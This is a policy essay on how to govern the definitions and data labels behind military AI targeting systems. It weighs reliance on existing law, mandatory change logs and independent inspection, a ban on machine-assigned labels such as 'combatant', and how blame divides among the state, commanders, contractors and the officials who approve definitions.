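Governments that see no need for new rules have a good argument. The law of armed conflict applies whatever technology an army uses, and the duty to verify a target does not depend on where the information came from. A commander who attacks a truck because of a label on a screen, without knowing what the label covers, has not verified the target. A new rule about annotation would add nothing to that duty, and might weaken it if officers came to treat a certified dataset as proof that each target was lawful. Existing law can also adapt, while a detailed regulation could be out of date within two years. GC REAIM argues that states must exercise due diligence, and that what this requires changes as risks change and technical practice improves.

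This position is compatible with secrecy and speed because it requires no disclosures or new approvals, but it doesn't ensure that the necessary evidence exists. To judge whether a commander acted reasonably, an investigator has to know what "military vehicle" meant on the day of the attack and what the commander had been told about it. If the contractor overwrote the old guidelines, nobody can establish either. The commander's lawyer has the same problem before the attack. People can't properly carry out or enforce the existing duty to verify without records that the law does not expressly require anyone to keep.

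### Minimum rules for labels

Supporters of binding data requirements want to fill that gap. They can argue that a commander cannot inspect thousands of training images during an operation, so someone has to check them beforehand. GC REAIM similarly says that developers should deal with risks early instead of leaving them to users, who may have little ability to correct faults in the system. Competition makes voluntary standards hard to maintain, because a company that spends more time on doubtful cases may lose the next contract to a cheaper rival. A rule that binds all bidders removes that disadvantage.

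General accuracy targets would not be enough, as an example in CIGI shows. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch found that a Google image service labelled a handheld thermometer a "gun" when a dark-skinned hand held it, but an "electronic device" when the hand was fair-skinned. A high average score could hide this error. A rule that required developers to report errors separately for each class and for relevant groups of people would give them a reason to look for such errors.

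A government can publish the requirement to keep a change log while keeping the log itself secret, but the public then has to trust whoever inspects it. Inspectors from outside the programme, with security clearances and the power to draw their own samples, would provide a real check that a form completed by the contractor would not. Even they could miss a bad definition if they only confirmed that every document existed, so they would also need the authority to ask why a class included what it did.

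Speed is a more serious objection. If a rule had required weeks of approval for every new dataset, companies could not have retrained Maven's models overnight when Russia invaded Ukraine, or, more likely, commanders would have ignored the rule. A rule that delayed only changed definitions, like the one suggested for weapons reviews, would avoid most of this problem, because new pictures of a vehicle whose definition had not changed, such as T-72s in snow, would need only a quick test. In an emergency, a named officer could approve a changed definition for a few days while reviewers examined it.

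Fixed numerical standards would be riskier than required records, because a contractor can raise its kappa without improving the labels. Of the three positions, this one has the best case, provided its rules are limited to records, reasons and independent checks. It supplies what existing law needs to work, without changing who makes decisions about targets.

### Categories that only people may assign

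Others would go further and forbid machines to assign certain categories. The obvious candidates are "combatant", "direct participant in hostilities" and "hostile intent", when applied to a person. On this view, no standard of data quality could make these labels acceptable, because a camera cannot show legal status or intent. GC REAIM likewise says that AI systems cannot interpret intent or assess context.

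A ban of this kind is practical to check because an inspector needs only the list of classes and a description of what the system does with them, not the training images or a disputed measure of accuracy. A government could also publish its list of forbidden classes without revealing much about its sensors to an enemy.

However, developers could evade a ban on certain class names by avoiding those names. A system that rates residents from 1 to 100 has no "combatant" class, but it can serve the same purpose once officers choose a cutoff. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover any output that selects or ranks people for attack. That would include many tools that supporters say only provide leads for analysts, and the two sides would then argue about when a lead becomes a selection. The answer depends on how officers use the scores, so an outsider could not settle the argument from the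 list of classes alone, and the rule's practical advantage would shrink.

The need for speed is also a reason to confine the ban to categories of people. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and software that waited for a person to decide that the missile was a threat might respond too late. Labels that protect people merit different treatment from labels that expose them to attack. An officer who pauses because software wrongly reports "possible child" or "hands raised" may lose a military opportunity, but a mistaken "combatant" label may lead to a civilian's death. GC REAIM describes designs in which the system flags a morally difficult case for a person instead of resolving it. Such warnings would be compatible with the ban, though officers would need to remember that the lack of a warning does not make an attack lawful.

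A narrow ban could supplement minimum records but not replace them, because most labels in this field, including "military vehicle", describe objects and would remain permitted.

### Who answers for a bad definition

When an attack breaches the law, the state is responsible for the conduct of its forces, whatever software influenced them. This matters most to victims, because the state owes them reparation whether or not they can identify the annotator or official at fault. State responsibility does less to deter future bad label definitions, because a state can pay compensation without finding out who approved the definition.

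Commanders are responsible for their own decisions to attack. They can also be criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. GC REAIM warns against extending this second doctrine to machines, because it depends on one person's authority over another. A mistaken label does not automatically make an officer criminally liable, since international criminal law requires proof of the person's state of mind.

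Contractors are harder to hold liable. GC REAIM notes that international law does not impose direct liability on companies, although expectations of corporate due diligence are growing. In the United States, a contractor can avoid liability for some claims over defective military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed any known dangers that the government was unaware of. A court would have to decide whether labelling guidelines count as specifications. If they do, this defence might protect a company that faithfully applied an official definition, but it might not if the company concealed its annotators' doubts.

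The official who approved the definition is the person these doctrines are least likely to identify, and often had the best opportunity to prevent the mistake. Suppose an official approves the rule on covered pickups for one valley, a contractor applies it, and a commander elsewhere attacks a farmer's truck. How the blame falls depends on what each of them recorded and knew:

- If the approval was limited to the valley and the screen displayed that limit, the commander misused the system.
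- If the official set no limit, or removed it to obtain more detections, the official is mainly at fault for the definition.
- If annotators had reported that they could not tell farm loads from weapons, and their managers withheld this from the government, much of the fault lies with the contractor.

In each case the commander still had to verify the target. The official's responsibility adds to that duty and cannot replace it, because otherwise commanders could use a signed definition to excuse careless attacks.

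A government could make the official's role traceable by requiring a named person to sign each definition that may lead to an attack, along with its purpose, region and expiry date. Officials who approve definitions carelessly would usually face professional sanctions, such as removal from the post, because negligence in writing a category is rarely a crime. Signing can become routine, and a cautious official may approve only vague wording. The reviewer would therefore need the power to return a definition that two trained annotators could not apply in the same way.
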